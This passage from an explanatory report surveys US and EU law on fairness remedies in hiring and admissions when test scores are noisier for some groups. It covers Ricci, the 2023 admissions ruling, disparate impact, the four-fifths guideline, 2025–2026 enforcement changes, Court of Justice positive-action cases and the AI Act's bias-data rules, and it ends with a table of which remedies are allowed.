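The legal risk also depends on whether an employer acts before or after a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful without strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for discrimination. But the Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.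 An employer who suspects that scores are noisier for some groups is therefore much safer improving future exams than changing results after a test has been given.

For colleges, the main decision is the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which ended race-conscious admissions in nearly all American higher education. The Court objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that their programs had no end point, and that they used race as a negative for some applicants and as a stereotype. A program to correct unequal accuracy could have a measurable goal and end once the scores improved, but it would almost certainly fail because it would still count race against some applicants. An expected-quality rule that discounted scores by race would almost certainly fail too.

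The ruling does not cover groups defined by high school or family income, so the college in the running example, which groups applicants by high school, could lawfully set different cutoffs. A college takes some legal risk if it picks such categories to change its racial mix. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision that upheld a race-neutral admissions plan at a Virginia high school. But in July 2025 the Justice Department warned organizations that receive federal money against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race.

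A separate legal doctrine, disparate impact, covers practices that treat everyone alike but affect groups differently. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for better jobs, because the rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with performance. An employer must justify such a practice. Even if it does, workers can win by identifying an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people. A more accurate test might be such an alternative.

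Employers often use the four-fifths guideline to check whether they are at legal risk. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. The guideline compares only selection rates, so it cannot detect unequal accuracy. An employer that hired equal shares of both groups would pass even if it hired a much larger share of the qualified people in one group than in the other.

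Federal enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine has largely stopped. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give it low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion and the commission's plan to rescind its guidelines go further. The 1991 statute remains in force, so workers can still sue, and some states, including California and Illinois, have broader laws. Employers now have less reason to fear federal enforcement if a test is noisier for one group, but the changes don't make it lawful to set different cutoffs by race or sex.

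A 2025 Supreme Court ruling may make different cutoffs legally riskier. The Court held unanimously that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof in job discrimination cases, so a rejected applicant from the group with more accurate scores can sue on the same terms as anyone else.

Hellman argued in 2020 that the law allows more uses of race than many programmers assume. For example, a model might use race only to decide which other facts to consider. If unstable housing predicted reoffending for White defendants but not for Black ones, the model could ignore it for Black defendants. Hellman contends that such uses of race don't always count as unequal treatment. The argument predates the 2023 ruling and now looks less likely to succeed in court.

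### European law

European Union law also bans direct discrimination in employment by sex or ethnic origin, but permits "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages. The Court of Justice has set limits on this in cases about women in public jobs. In 1995 it rejected an automatic preference for women over equally qualified men. In 1997 it accepted a preference for equally qualified women where the employer also considered each candidate's individual circumstances. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could favor a less qualified candidate who was qualified enough for the post.

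Group-specific cutoffs appear to cross that line, because they automatically give preference to some people with lower scores. An employer could argue that when scores are very noisy, candidates with somewhat different scores are equally qualified as far as anyone can tell. The Court has not ruled on that argument. It has been more permissive about earlier stages of selection, and in 2000 it accepted German rules that reserved some training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women.

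European courts are also wary of estimates based on group averages. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. That case concerned insurance, but an employer who discounted women's scores for being less reliable would probably meet the same objection.

The EU's AI Act treats software for hiring and university admissions as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for bias, and their instructions must, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups. The act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that data protection law otherwise restricts, but only to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with outside parties,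 and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

This permission helps developers find out that scores are noisier for one ethnic group and build a better model. It does not authorize a university to apply different cutoffs, and developers must eventually delete the data, so it doesn't provide a lasting record of applicants' groups. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. It also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027.

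### Where each remedy stands

The table shows the legal position in late 2026. The American columns cover race and, for hiring, also sex. The European column covers hiring, for groups defined by sex or ethnic origin.

| Remedy | American hiring | American admissions | European hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cutoffs, bonus points or scores standardized within groups | Barred for tests | Barred | Mostly barred; preference between equally qualified candidates allowed with individual review |
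| Expected-quality rule that uses group membership | Barred for tests | Barred | Probably barred |
| Reserved places | Mostly barred | Barred | Mostly barred for jobs; allowed for some training places |
| Reading order balanced between groups | Untested, probably barred | Untested, probably barred | Untested |
| Extra tests for one group only | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Cutoffs based on high school, income or thin files | Allowed, unless a substitute for race or sex | Allowed, unless a substitute for race | Allowed if justified |
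| Score bands, or better tests for everyone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Group data used only to check accuracy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards |

American law makes a partial exception for reserved places in hiring. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court accepted limited voluntary plans to correct severe imbalances in a workforce, but the reasoning in its 2023 admissions ruling makes the future of such plans doubtful.

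A balanced reading order is hard to classify because human reviewers still make the final decision. The order may not affect anyone's result if they read every file, but if they stop once their places are filled, someone lower on the list loses a chance because of race or sex. A court would probably treat that like a different cutoff. Offering extra tests to only one race or sex carries a similar legal risk, since the others lose an opportunity to improve their scores. A selector can avoid most of that risk by offering a second test to anyone whose file contains little information.
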